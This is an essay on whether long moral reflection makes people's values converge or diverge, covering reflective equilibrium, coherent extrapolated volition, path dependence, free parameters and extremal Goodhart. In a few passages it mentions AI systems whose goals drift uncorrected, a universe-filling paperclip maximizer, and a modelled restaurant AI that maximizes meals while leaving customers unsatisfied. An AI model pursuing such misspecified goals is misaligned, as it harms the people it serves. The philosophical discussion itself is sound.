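# Reflection as an amplifier of small initial differences in values

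## What it means for reflection to amplify a difference in values

In moral philosophy, reflection means revising one's values by weighing arguments, cases and principles against each other. People do it when a thought experiment casts doubt on a principle they hold, or when a principle they find convincing implies that something they have always done is wrong. Under some proposals for guiding very capable AI systems, the AI would act on what people would want after long, well-informed reflection, which may be quite unlike what they ask for today. The hope is that reflection brings people's values closer together, but there is also an argument that it drives them apart, because small differences in starting intuitions, framing and the order of arguments compound.

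Suppose two people, Ines and Tom, give the same answer to 96 out of 100 moral questions. Each then gets ten thousand years, good health, every book ever written and nothing to do except work out what matters. When they answer the hundred questions again, they might agree on 99, still disagree on the same four, or disagree on forty and each find the other's ideal world horrifying. Nobody can run this experiment, so the evidence has to come from substitutes such as simulations, short experiments, biographies and repeated runs of language models.

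### Reflective equilibrium

The standard account of where reflection leads comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who built on an idea of Nelson Goodman's. A person starts from her considered judgments, the moral verdicts she reaches when she is informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other. When her principles and judgments all fit together, she is in reflective equilibrium.

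How far reflection can move a person depends on the version of reflective equilibrium she uses. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a narrow version that only smooths out irregularities in what she already thought. In the wide version, she considers every plausible principle along with the arguments for and against it, which no real person could finish doing. Rawls allowed that someone's sense of justice might or might not shift radically in the process. Two people using the narrow version barely move, so the gap between them barely changes, whereas the wide version could make it much larger or much smaller.

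Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Suppose Ines and Tom both hold three judgments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

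Ines and Tom then consider the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It fits their verdicts about the judge and the bridge but contradicts their verdict about diverting the trolley. Ines likes the principle enough to give up that verdict, while Tom keeps the verdict and looks for a different principle. Neither has made a mistake by the method's standards, but they now disagree about a case on which they used to agree.

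### Coherent extrapolated volition

This matters most for the AI proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should do if its builders could make it do whatever they chose. He starts with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his *volition*, because Fred would pick B if he knew where the diamond was.

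Extrapolation is the step from the decision to the volition. A person's extrapolated values are the ones they would hold after idealized reflection, with better information and more time to think. The step is tiny for the boxes but enormous for a question like how to write the code of a benevolent AI, especially since Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and would need years of education first. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

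CEV applies the same step to everybody. The AI would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The last condition reflects Yudkowsky's wish not to extrapolate each person in isolation, since people change each other's minds. Ines and Tom thinking in separate rooms are therefore only a partial model of his proposal. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions for extrapolating an individual: more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some extra self-control.

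Yudkowsky introduced three rough quantities for describing how an extrapolation goes.

- **Spread** is unpredictability in what the person would want. If the best forecast is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, and you would complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would need a long education first, and at long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

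All three apply to a single person. *Coherence* deals with disagreement between people. Yudkowsky defined it as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that have little spread or muddle on the matter, without strong disagreement from others. Strength and clarity count along with numbers, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI acts where wishes cohere and otherwise leaves options open. Blocking a narrow range of bad futures takes less agreement than steering toward a narrow range of good ones, though in the same essay he had second thoughts about building these weightings in from the start. If the whole extrapolation turns out too chaotic, the AI must not guess and should instead call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

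If reflection amplifies differences, then the further the AI extrapolates people's values, the less agreement it finds and the less it is allowed to do. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone's extrapolated self might object to being turned into paperclips, while people go on disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the former and leave the choice of toppings alone. Shared objections would probably outlast other agreements, but a CEV that can only veto would do much less than the one people usually discuss.

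Yudkowsky expected reflection to reduce at least some disagreements, because many rest on factual errors or bad thinking that more knowledge and thought would correct. He also accepted that humanity's extrapolated wishes might not cohere, and insisted that nobody should rig the procedure to produce agreement. Still, he said he could live with a rule to extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere. This rule makes sense only if extrapolating further tends to narrow differences. If it widens them, the designer should stop early and accept less-informed wishes. Whether reflection narrows or widens differences therefore matters even to someone who no longer expects full agreement.

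Some recent alignment work does not depend on whether reflection amplifies differences in values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) bases its minimum standards on what almost any goal requires, such as accuracy and honesty.

### The gap ratio

One number is enough to keep the possible outcomes apart:

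$$R = \frac{\text{gap after reflection}}{\text{gap before reflection}}$$

Ines and Tom start with four disagreements out of a hundred. If they end with twelve, R is 3, and reflection has *amplified* the difference. If they end with four, R is 1 and the difference has *persisted*. If they end with one, R is 0.25 and they have *converged*, even though a disagreement remains. Philosophers often use "converge" in a much stronger sense, to mean that everybody arrives at the same endpoint. The weaker sense is close to one that Freivogel uses. He compares how much two reasoners agree before and after, and counts any increase in agreement as convergence to some extent.

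The ratio R does not measure how much a disagreement matters. A gap that grows from one question in a thousand to one in a hundred has an R of 10 and may still not matter to anybody, whereas a gap that grows from 40 questions in a hundred to 60 has an R of only 1.5 and could ruin a joint project. The initial gap also limits how large R can be. Two people who start out disagreeing on 60 questions in a hundred cannot get an R above 1.67, so large ratios can only come from people who began close together.

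Reflection also leads people to form opinions on matters they had never thought about, and it's not obvious how to score those. Freivogel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Folke Tersman between sets of beliefs that differ and sets that contradict each other. If Ines has formed a view on the moral status of insects and Tom has none, their beliefs differ without contradicting each other. Anyone measuring R has to fix the list of questions beforehand and decide how to score a question on which someone has no view. Otherwise the gap can grow just because there are more opinions to compare.

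### Cases, principles and futures

"Values" can mean at least three things here: judgments about particular cases, general principles, and the futures a person would choose if they could. R can differ for each.

Suppose the hundred questions are about how to treat a fixed group of people, such as who gets a scarce medicine. Ines and Tom both start with the loose idea that well-being matters, and they disagree on four of the questions. After long reflection, Ines holds that one should maximize total well-being, and Tom average well-being. For a fixed group of people, these two rules rank every option identically, because the average is the total divided by a constant. If both apply their rules consistently and agree on the facts, they no longer disagree on any of the questions, so R for cases is zero.

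Their principles, meanwhile, used to be vaguely the same and now conflict. If asked to design the far future, Ines may want a huge population with decent lives, while Tom may want a much smaller one with superb lives. A researcher who asked them only the medicine questions would report that they had converged completely.

The opposite pattern is also possible, where practical disagreement shrinks while the deeper disagreement remains. Knight recounts that Rawls, in his later work, hoped people with incompatible religious and philosophical doctrines could agree on the same liberal political principles, each for their own reasons.

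Futures matter most for CEV because a superintelligence would be choosing among them, but judgments about cases are far easier to collect. Those judgments are evidence about CEV only to the extent that the gap in cases and the gap in futures grow and shrink together. The medicine example gives a reason to doubt that they always do.

### Lasting disagreement, and one person with several endpoints

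Amplification is the ratio of disagreement after reflection to disagreement before it, so measuring it requires both amounts. People can think hard for decades and still disagree without reflection having amplified their differences. If Ines and Tom finish with four disagreements, they may have started with one, four or thirty.

Persistence and amplification are also easy to confuse when reading the philosophical literature. Freivogel classifies the critics who doubt that reflective equilibrium brings people together. Most of them, going back to Peter Singer in 1974, argue that the method is too conservative, so people's starting differences survive it. If they are right, R is near 1, which is persistence. Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue instead that new differences can arise during the process, either because the order of the steps matters or because the method leaves open which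 adjustment to make. R can exceed 1 only if differences grow during reflection, so their argument bears more directly on amplification. In practice, it helps to trace a disagreement back, as T. M. Scanlon recommends in Knight's summary, and ask whether the two people started from different judgments, revised them differently later, or considered different principles.

Differences that emerge during reflection are a further complication, because they can emerge for one person too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who begin from the same point and consider the same cases. Then they reach a case where an intuition conflicts with a principle. For example, someone who believes in maximizing average well-being might hear an argument that eugenics would do it. Such a person can override the intuition, put the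 case aside for later, change the principle, or change how closely a case must match the principle to fall under it. Tweedledee overrides his intuition and Tweedledum changes his principle. Their views may never converge again, even though both have applied the method correctly.

This is *path dependence*, meaning that the endpoint depends on the route. According to Knight, Rawls granted that the course of reflection might affect which principles even a single person settles on. Path dependence is a different claim from amplification. The gap between the two Tweedles was zero at the start, so R is undefined and reflection had no difference to amplify.

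Either claim can be true without the other. Ines and Tom might each have exactly one possible endpoint, whatever order they read the books in, and those two endpoints might be very far apart. Or they might each have hundreds of possible endpoints, all in one region so small that any two are closer together than Ines and Tom were at the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter agree with Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath that people can all be sure of reaching one shared equilibrium only if each of them has a unique one. People can move closer together without meeting that condition.

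Treating the two claims as one can make amplification look much better supported than it is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that reflection is pure noise, so that each person independently flips each of their hundred yes-or-no answers with a probability of 5%. Ines and Tom, who started four answers apart, will end up about 12.7 apart on average. That gives an R above 3, which looks like dramatic amplification. But two copies of Ines, who start with identical answers, would end up about 9.5 apart on average. The original difference between Ines and Tom therefore accounts for only about 3.2 of the final 12.7, which is less than the four they started with.

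We can detect this by running the same reasoner through reflection twice and measuring how far apart the results are. Nobody can do that with a human being over ten thousand years, but it is easy with a simulation or a language model. If two different reasoners end up much further apart than two runs of one reasoner, and the excess is larger than the gap they started with, then reflection has amplified the initial difference. Run-to-run variation would still be a problem for CEV, even if everyone on the planet were a copy of Ines. It is close to what Yudkowsky meant by spread, and he wrote that enough spread would make the proposal fail.

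## The argument that differences compound, and the case for convergence

The argument for amplification is easiest to check as a chain of claims:

1. People begin reflecting with slightly different values.
2. Many conflicts among a person's values have more than one acceptable resolution.
3. In those conflicts, something small tips the choice, such as a passing intuition, the wording of a case or the order in which arguments arrive.
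4. Each choice constrains later ones.
5. Nothing outside the person corrects a bad choice, in the way that observation corrects a false belief about the world.

If all of this is true, people who start with similar values can end up with very different ones. Few people dispute that starting values differ, and the trolley example, where Ines gave up a verdict that Tom kept, shows that a conflict can have two acceptable resolutions. Most of the dispute is about what leads people to choose one resolution over another, how much early choices constrain later ones, and whether anything brings a person who has diverged back toward the others.

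### Mood, order and wording

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky identified what is right with an enormous computation that includes every argument that would sway him if he heard it. On this view, his present values approximate the ones he would hold after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent that extrapolation is coherent. Marcello Herreshoff replied in a comment that he saw no reason to expect coherence, even for one person, because evolution put human values together piecemeal and they lack the tidiness of arithmetic. He wrote that there could be butterfly effects, in which the order of the arguments or the listener's mood influences which ones she comes to trust, and even a cup of coffee might decide a dilemma.

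Herreshoff also asked what to do if someone who considers all the arguments could end up in more than one *basin of attraction*, a set of starting points from which a process reaches the same resting point. There might even be no basins. Later writers on the same forum, LessWrong, worried that one person might have several eventual equilibria, or might move between basins forever as she reviews arguments she has already considered.

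Philosophers had found similar problems in *full-information accounts*, according to which what is good for a person is what she would want if she vividly knew all the relevant facts. David Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can reach her in different forms, such as words or pictures, and that the form affects what she wants. David Sobel (1994) pointed out that to compare the lives open to her, she would have to know each from the inside, and living one changes how she experiences the next. Wiping her memory between lives only postpones the problem until she has to remember them all at once. Connie Rosati (1995) argued that anyone able to absorb so much would be so different from the original person that her wishes might have no authority over that person.

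Somebody also has to set up the conditions for reflection, and *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* lists some of the judgment calls this requires. Years of solitude could distort a person's thinking, but any companions would influence it too. If the outside world is on pause, she loses the desperation that makes some people devote their lives to a cause. Without rivals, she has nobody to impress, which might make her thinking purer or might disconnect her values from anything that motivates her in ordinary life. Even an AI adviser that tries to be neutral has to choose how to word things.

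These are good reasons to think that small things could change a person's choice, and psychologists have measured order effects on moral judgments in short experiments. But Herreshoff's comment and the objections to full information are about whether one person's reflection would always lead to the same answer. They support path dependence without showing whether Ines and Tom would end up further apart than two copies of Ines.

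### Luck and temperament

Reflection amplifies the difference between Ines and Tom only if that difference helps determine which way their answers go. Luck alone would drive even two copies of Ines apart, as the example of randomly flipped answers showed.

Suppose that luck plays no part, and that Ines and Tom face the same hundred conflicts between a simple principle and a stubborn intuition. The conflicts are scored from 1 to 100, one at each score, by how much it hurts to abandon the intuition. Ines chooses the principle at scores up to 60, and Tom at scores up to 55. Two copies of Ines would always agree. Ines and Tom disagree about the five conflicts scored from 56 to 60, entirely because of their temperaments. If they worked through a million such conflicts, they would still disagree about five in a hundred or so. That share can grow only if their choice in one conflict changes what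 they do in later ones, so the argument that differences compound depends heavily on the claim that choices constrain each other.

### How one choice constrains the next

A principle can govern many cases at once. Suppose Ines's principle against killing one person to save five also settles twenty other questions on the list, on topics such as wartime bombing and self-driving cars, and each time contradicts a verdict she shared with Tom. If she follows it in every case, their disagreements rise from four to twenty-four, and R is 6. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2004 about a single person, whose uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions.

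Early choices may also become harder to reverse. The same essay on moral uncertainty mentions a model of deliberation in which a person's attachment to her principles strengthens each time she brings her views into equilibrium. The same argument would then meet much more resistance in year nine thousand than in year one.

But constraints can also bring people together. Ines believed each of those twenty verdicts before she adopted the principle, and each is a reason to drop it. She and Tom agree on 96 of the hundred questions, so most of the verdicts that restrain her would restrain him too. In Yudkowsky's example of a wish that reduces unpredictability, someone can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. If Ines and Tom both want to be nicer, that wish could lead them to the same views from different starting points. Because choices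 constrain each other, small differences can have large effects, but we still need to know whether the constraints come mostly from what two people share or from where they differ.

Stuart Armstrong objects to CEV partly because he doesn't trust even his own extrapolated values. In a 2013 story about how far a series of choices could take someone, he imagines seven successive versions of himself, most of whom change their values in a way that seems right to them at the time. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more. Armstrong 2 makes himself a perfectly altruistic utilitarian towards humans and begins to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should rank above animals, so he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has clearly defined sentience and extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 thinks about viruses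 and doubts the line between living and nonliving, so he values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 finds art in everything and values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that such a drift is possible. He wants his initial values to dominate when there is a large conflict. He gives no extra weight to Armstrong 7's values for having developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept any values.

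Several readers thought the reasoning failed long before it reached the rocks. A blurry boundary around sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient, and a smarter Armstrong 4 would look for a way to value creatures by degree. Valuing "all worthwhile things" is circular, which a smarter Armstrong 5 should notice. These objections seem right about this chain, but they don't provide a general test for bad steps. One reader imagined showing the story to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one, and the human, who doesn't know, asks it to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe. Giving the original Armstrong a veto over the final result would prevent the worst outcomes, but another reader pointed out that a committed racist could use the same veto to stay racist.

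The story has only one person in it, so there is no difference between people for reflection to amplify, but we can add a second person. Suppose Ines and Tom have both reached Armstrong 3's position and differ only in how much vague boundaries bother them. Ines can live with an unclear definition of sentience and stops there, while Tom can't, and goes on to the rocks. They might have agreed about every ordinary case, but now one of them wants to abolish the other. Armstrong made the chain up, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does suggest worrying about small differences that affect every step, as Tom's discomfort with vagueness does, more than about a disagreement over a single case, which might come up only once.

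Long chains of reflection don't have to separate people. One of Armstrong's readers observed that if reflection has few resting points, the process determines the outcome more than the starting values do. Another imagined ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand resting points, an average of ten billion starting points for each resting point. If the starting points that lead to each resting point form one compact region, two people who start close enough together will usually finish together. They would separate only if they started on opposite sides of a border between regions.

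### Free parameters

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to agree on what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They see today's moral agreement as little evidence of this, partly because people have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, whichever directions they took.

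MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument depends on whether there are moral truths that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. If there are, they think people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but less likely to act on them, because the truth would probably strike most people as very weird. If there are none, they see little reason to expect agreement, because ethics has many *free parameters*, which are choices that neither the facts nor consistency can settle.

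MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would still not agree nearly enough. They would have to settle what happiness is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. People who are not utilitarians face further choices about what makes a life go well, what matters besides welfare, and how to trade different goods against each other. If each additional unit of some good matters less than the last, they also need to agree on the exact mathematical form of the decline.

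People can differ in how they reflect as well as in the values they start with. They may resolve conflicts among their preferences differently, and some may not care about consistency at all. They may also differ in how much weight they give intuitions against simplicity and explanatory power, which arguments they find persuasive, and how far from their present views they will let those arguments take them.

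Open choices about what is good make it very unlikely that two people will agree on everything. Suppose there are a hundred such choices, and Ines and Tom are so alike that they have a 95% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. On average they agree on 95, but the chance that they agree on all hundred is only about 0.6%. MacAskill and Moorhouse need only this low chance of complete agreement for their argument, because they think a future has to be right in nearly every respect to capture most of the possible value. The argument doesn't show that R is above 1, because Ines and Tom could still disagree on some choices after reflection and be closer than they were before it.

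Open choices about how to reflect are more threatening because they are differences that recur. They include how much Ines will give up for a simple principle and how little vagueness Tom will tolerate. But one such choice can also prevent drift, since someone who refuses to let reflection take her far from her present views won't follow Armstrong to the rocks. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would accept only a constrained process, such as one that can't question their religion or their environmentalism. If everyone reflected like that, most differences would simply persist.

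### Correction from outside

The claim that nothing corrects a person's values resembles one made about AI. Yudkowsky has argued that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but that nothing corrects its wrong goals as long as it behaves well in the situations its training covered. An AI could hold many different sets of goals consistently after reflection. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AI minds to be messy piles of parts whose eventual behaviour depends on exactly how they resolve their internal tensions.

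Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks which part of the argument that AI values will stray doesn't apply to humans. Human minds are also messy, and people also resolve their internal tensions in ways that depend on particulars. Humans start out more alike than a human and an AI, but Carlsmith calls the idea that they robustly converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He doesn't conclude that humans must diverge. He thinks plenty of people would make far better use of the universe than an AI that fills it with paperclips, and he questions several of the assumptions behind the AI argument. But he argues that anyone who predicts that AI values will stray because nothing outside corrects them needs to explain why human values won't, especially if they also think that slightly wrong values lead to terrible results under extreme optimization.

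A lack of correction doesn't make differences grow. If two watches are a minute apart and nobody resets them, they stay a minute apart unless one runs faster than the other. In their 2010 criticism of reflective equilibrium, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who confidently judges that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could apply the method flawlessly, bring his other beliefs into line with that judgment and reach equilibrium with it intact. This is a serious problem for the method, but it shows how an initial difference can persist, not how it can grow.

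People's own reactions can also substitute for outside correction. If a principle implies that Ines should do something horrible, her horror can count against the principle, much as a failed prediction counts against a theory. If Tom feels the same horror at the same verdict, he and Ines get the same correction. But reflection can change these reactions too. Armstrong 7 is no longer horrified by the idea of killing everything, so he lacks that reaction when he most needs it to correct him.

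### Mistakes and shared psychology

The simplest reason to expect convergence is that many moral disagreements rest on mistakes. As MacAskill and Moorhouse grant, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Others reason badly from principles they share, and would see the error once somebody pointed it out. If three of Ines and Tom's four disagreements rest on such mistakes, correcting them leaves one, so R is 0.25 before any compounding starts. The remaining disagreement would have to turn into more than four to cancel the gain.

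This argument counts against the idea that people's starting differences are mostly differences in values, and it is probably right about many everyday disputes. But better information can also expose disagreements in values. Suppose Ines and Tom both eat fish and believe that fish feel nothing. If they learn that fish feel pain, Ines may stop eating them, while Tom may realize that he only ever cared about people. Correcting mistakes also can't offset any drift that continues after they have the facts right.

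In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues for convergence on the grounds that humans share a psychology. If three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, the idea of giving each a third is bound to occur to all of them. He expects people without serious neurological abnormalities to share intuitions about symmetry and simplicity, and he doubts that anyone can be sure a present disagreement between them is unresolvable. He thinks two people's views might be much closer than they are now if both knew every fact and had a million years to think, but he allows that they might not be.

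Shared psychology may mean that people start out with similar values, but this does little to answer the argument for amplification, which already assumes that they do. It is a better objection to the claim that small things tip people in different directions. Logic allows endless ways to divide a pie among three people, but they still settle on thirds because they share the intuition that favors equal shares. It is unclear how far this extends to other cases. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined two fully rational and informed people, Bob, who ends up wanting to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and Sally, who follows only rules that everyone could will. Nothing about human psychology obviously rules this out. Another reader thought that full information would itself make people more sympathetic, since an extrapolated person would know everyone's life story as well as she knows her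 friends' and would come to care about them all. That might be true of most people, but many people know someone's life story well and still strongly dislike them.

### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith makes the bolder claim that talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. A fully rational person, for Smith, has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together as well as possible. He holds that what a person has reason to do in a situation is what she would want herself to do there if she were fully rational. He also holds that people who argue about reasons are talking about the same thing, and not just about what each of them happens to want. As grounds for optimism about convergence, he points to the agreement that moral argument has produced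 about matters like slavery.

If Smith is right, conflicts among values seem to have several acceptable resolutions only to people who haven't finished thinking. However, the presupposition could be false, and Smith accepts that there would then be no reasons of the kind he describes. Consistency doesn't seem enough to guarantee agreement. Ines's wish to maximize total well-being and Tom's wish to maximize average well-being can each be consistent with everything else they want, so Smith needs some reason why full rationality would rule one of them out.

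The historical evidence is hard to interpret as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three other explanations for the recent spread of liberal values. It may have been a single wave of change that could easily have gone differently, or it may have come from what suits industrial economies or from pressure to fit in with trading partners and avoid wars. They give the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. In a survey, this would look like moral convergence, though reflection had little to do with it.

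### Hearing the arguments in every order

An idealized reasoner could hear the arguments in every possible order, with a separate copy of her for each one. Twenty arguments can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, but a thought experiment can include that many copies. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a smaller version, in which a person studies simulated copies of herself to learn, for example, what she would value had she read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after discovering LessWrong instead of before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of reflections from different starting points.

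If all her copies agree, the order didn't matter. If they disagree, she could count votes, let them debate, or defer to the one she most admires, but choosing among these is another judgment call. So hearing every order doesn't guarantee one answer per person.

Comparing many copies of each person is fairer than comparing one reflection from each. Suppose that half of Ines's copies end up favouring total well-being and half average well-being, and that Tom's copies split the same way. If Ines and Tom each reflected once, they would have a 50% chance of disagreeing, even though their two groups of copies don't differ. This defeats the argument that differences compound in cases where mood or the order of the arguments decides the outcome, since those chance effects average out across copies. But if Ines keeps choosing simplicity and Tom keeps choosing intuition whatever order the arguments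 come in, comparing their copies will still reveal that difference.

### Several acceptable endpoints

Yudkowsky answered Herreshoff by restating the rule that the AI should act only where wishes cohere. This rule makes divergence less dangerous but doesn't make it less likely.

He had already gone further in his 2004 essay. There he accepts that different reasonable ways of defining volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the destiny of the species. He is content with that as long as humanity ends up in what he calls a Nice Place to Live. He therefore accepts every step of the argument but denies that the conclusion is a disaster.

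The reply is fairly convincing for one person. If Ines could end up with any of forty sets of values, and she would be glad to live in the world that each of them recommends, she needn't care much which one she gets. The reply fails if one of the forty is Armstrong 7. It is also much weaker when the endpoints belong to different people, because Ines and Tom might each be happy with every world their own possible values recommend, yet have no world that suits them both. They don't need to share an ideal, but they do need at least one world that both would still call good after ten thousand years of thinking about it. The more exacting their values have become by then, the harder that world will be to find.

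## From similar judgments to very different ideal futures

People's values can become more exacting without anyone changing their mind about an ordinary case. Ines and Tom might keep judging everyday questions almost exactly as they do now, yet arrive at very different ideal futures when they turn those judgments into general principles.

### Drawing a line through familiar cases

Suppose everyday life only offers amounts of some good between 0 and 1. Ines and Tom agree that an amount of 0 is worth 0, but Ines thinks an amount of 1 is worth 1.00 and Tom thinks it is worth 1.02. They could be friends for decades without noticing the difference. Each then looks for a principle that fits these judgments and picks the simplest one, a straight line. At an amount of 100, Ines's line gives 100 and Tom's gives 102. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 2, although neither has revised a judgment.

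That is a hundredfold increase, but a fairly harmless one. Tom's figure is still only 2% above Ines's, and both want as much of the good as they can get. They would disagree only if 100 units of it cost between 100 and 102.

A gap of the same size makes ideal futures differ more when one person's value is positive and the other's is negative. Suppose the amount is the number of people added to the world, each with a life barely worth living. Ines adds up everyone's well-being and counts each extra person as +0.01. Tom first subtracts a small amount, which philosophers call a critical level, from each person's well-being, so he counts each extra person as −0.01. The gap is still 0.02 for one person and 2 for a hundred, but Ines wants as many of these people as possible and Tom wants none.

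How far apart they end up also depends on the kind of principle they fit, which the familiar cases don't determine. Suppose they had also judged an amount of 0.5, with Tom 0.02 below Ines there and 0.02 above her at 1. If each of them drew a quadratic curve through the three points, they would be 1,190 apart at 100. But curves that level off at 1.50 for Ines and 1.53 for Tom can fit their original judgments at 0 and 1 perfectly, and would leave them only about 0.03 apart at 100.

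### Why moral systems agree about ordinary cases

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argued that moral systems diverge in much this way. He starts with happiness surveys, in which Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10 and Latin American countries come top when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Children learn the word "happy" from easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Those examples fit either meaning, so one child may grow up using the word mostly for satisfaction with life and another mostly for positive emotion. Both will call Costa Rica happier than North Korea, but they will disagree about whether it is happier than Finland. They might agree on 99.9% of such questions and never find out that they mean different things by the word.

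Alexander thinks people form their moral systems in a similar way, by fitting them to the same ordinary cases. Nearly everyone approves of giving to charity and disapproves of stealing from the poor. With unlimited power, though, a consistent utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a consistent religious believer might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track, where passengers can take any of them, and then run to opposite ends of the map.

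The argument requires only that different moral views recommend the same things at first, even if these final futures are exaggerated and few utilitarians would choose the one with the rats. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's essay on convergence, explain why the views might agree at first. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters wants people to be healthy, and so does someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters, though neither values health for its own sake. Once everybody is healthy and rich, there is little left to do except pursue the ends themselves, and these can conflict. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

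They imagine two people who each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and they may match a very long way down. Eventually the shared items run out, and one person's next step rules out the other's. If this is right, people agree today partly because scarce resources limit them to the early items, which both lists share.

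Some means would stay useful even in a rich world. Ines and Tom will both need knowledge and engineering, whatever they want to build. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people tend to produce less of a thing when they value it only as a means. Somebody who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more than somebody who just wants to be well read.

### Extremal Goodhart between humans

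According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In one version, *extremal Goodhart*, two measures agree well over a limited range of options but stop agreeing when somebody searches a much larger range for the option that scores highest on one of them. That option might do no better on the other measure than one picked at random. Writers on AI risk use this to argue for *value fragility*, the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless future.

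Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply the argument to people. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future, nobody gets bored, so a single perfect experience repeats forever. In another, everyone lives inside a machine that gives them wonderful simulated experiences. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such futures. If those friends would still endorse these futures after reflection, then Yudkowsky should regard handing them the universe much as he regards handing it to a machine that makes paperclips.

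Carlsmith also follows this reasoning to a conclusion he doesn't accept. If any small difference in values is fatal, Ines should worry about her own future self, whose values might shift slightly after she reads a book or falls in love. The only safe dictator would be Ines as she is now. That seems like a good reason to doubt that small differences are always fatal, though some could be.

One of his examples compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. The two groups tend to think alike and read the same blogs. They agree about anaesthetics, famine relief and most of what anyone can do today. But with unlimited power, he writes, classical utilitarians would seek Bliss and negative utilitarians would seek Nothingness.

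The two camps have similar members, but the difference in their values isn't small. A classical utilitarian gives happiness full weight and a strict negative utilitarian gives it none. By contrast, Ines, who thinks ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering, differs only slightly from Tom, who thinks it takes twelve. They would both welcome any world with a ratio of happiness to suffering above twelve and prefer an empty universe to any world with a ratio below ten. The conflict between the camps is also lopsided. An empty universe is a total loss for the classical utilitarian, but the negative utilitarian has no complaint about a universe of pure bliss, because it contains no suffering. The negative utilitarian objects to bliss only when it comes with some suffering or a risk of it.

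A mathematical result shows how bad one person's ideal future could be by the standards of someone who values all the same things. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that cares about every attribute its designers care about and always prefers more of each, but may trade them off differently. Such an AI will end up at a point where it can't get more of one attribute without giving up some of another. They proved that every such point, however poorly the designers rate it, is the favorite of some possible AI of this kind. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it maximizes meals and leaves customers with no satisfaction.

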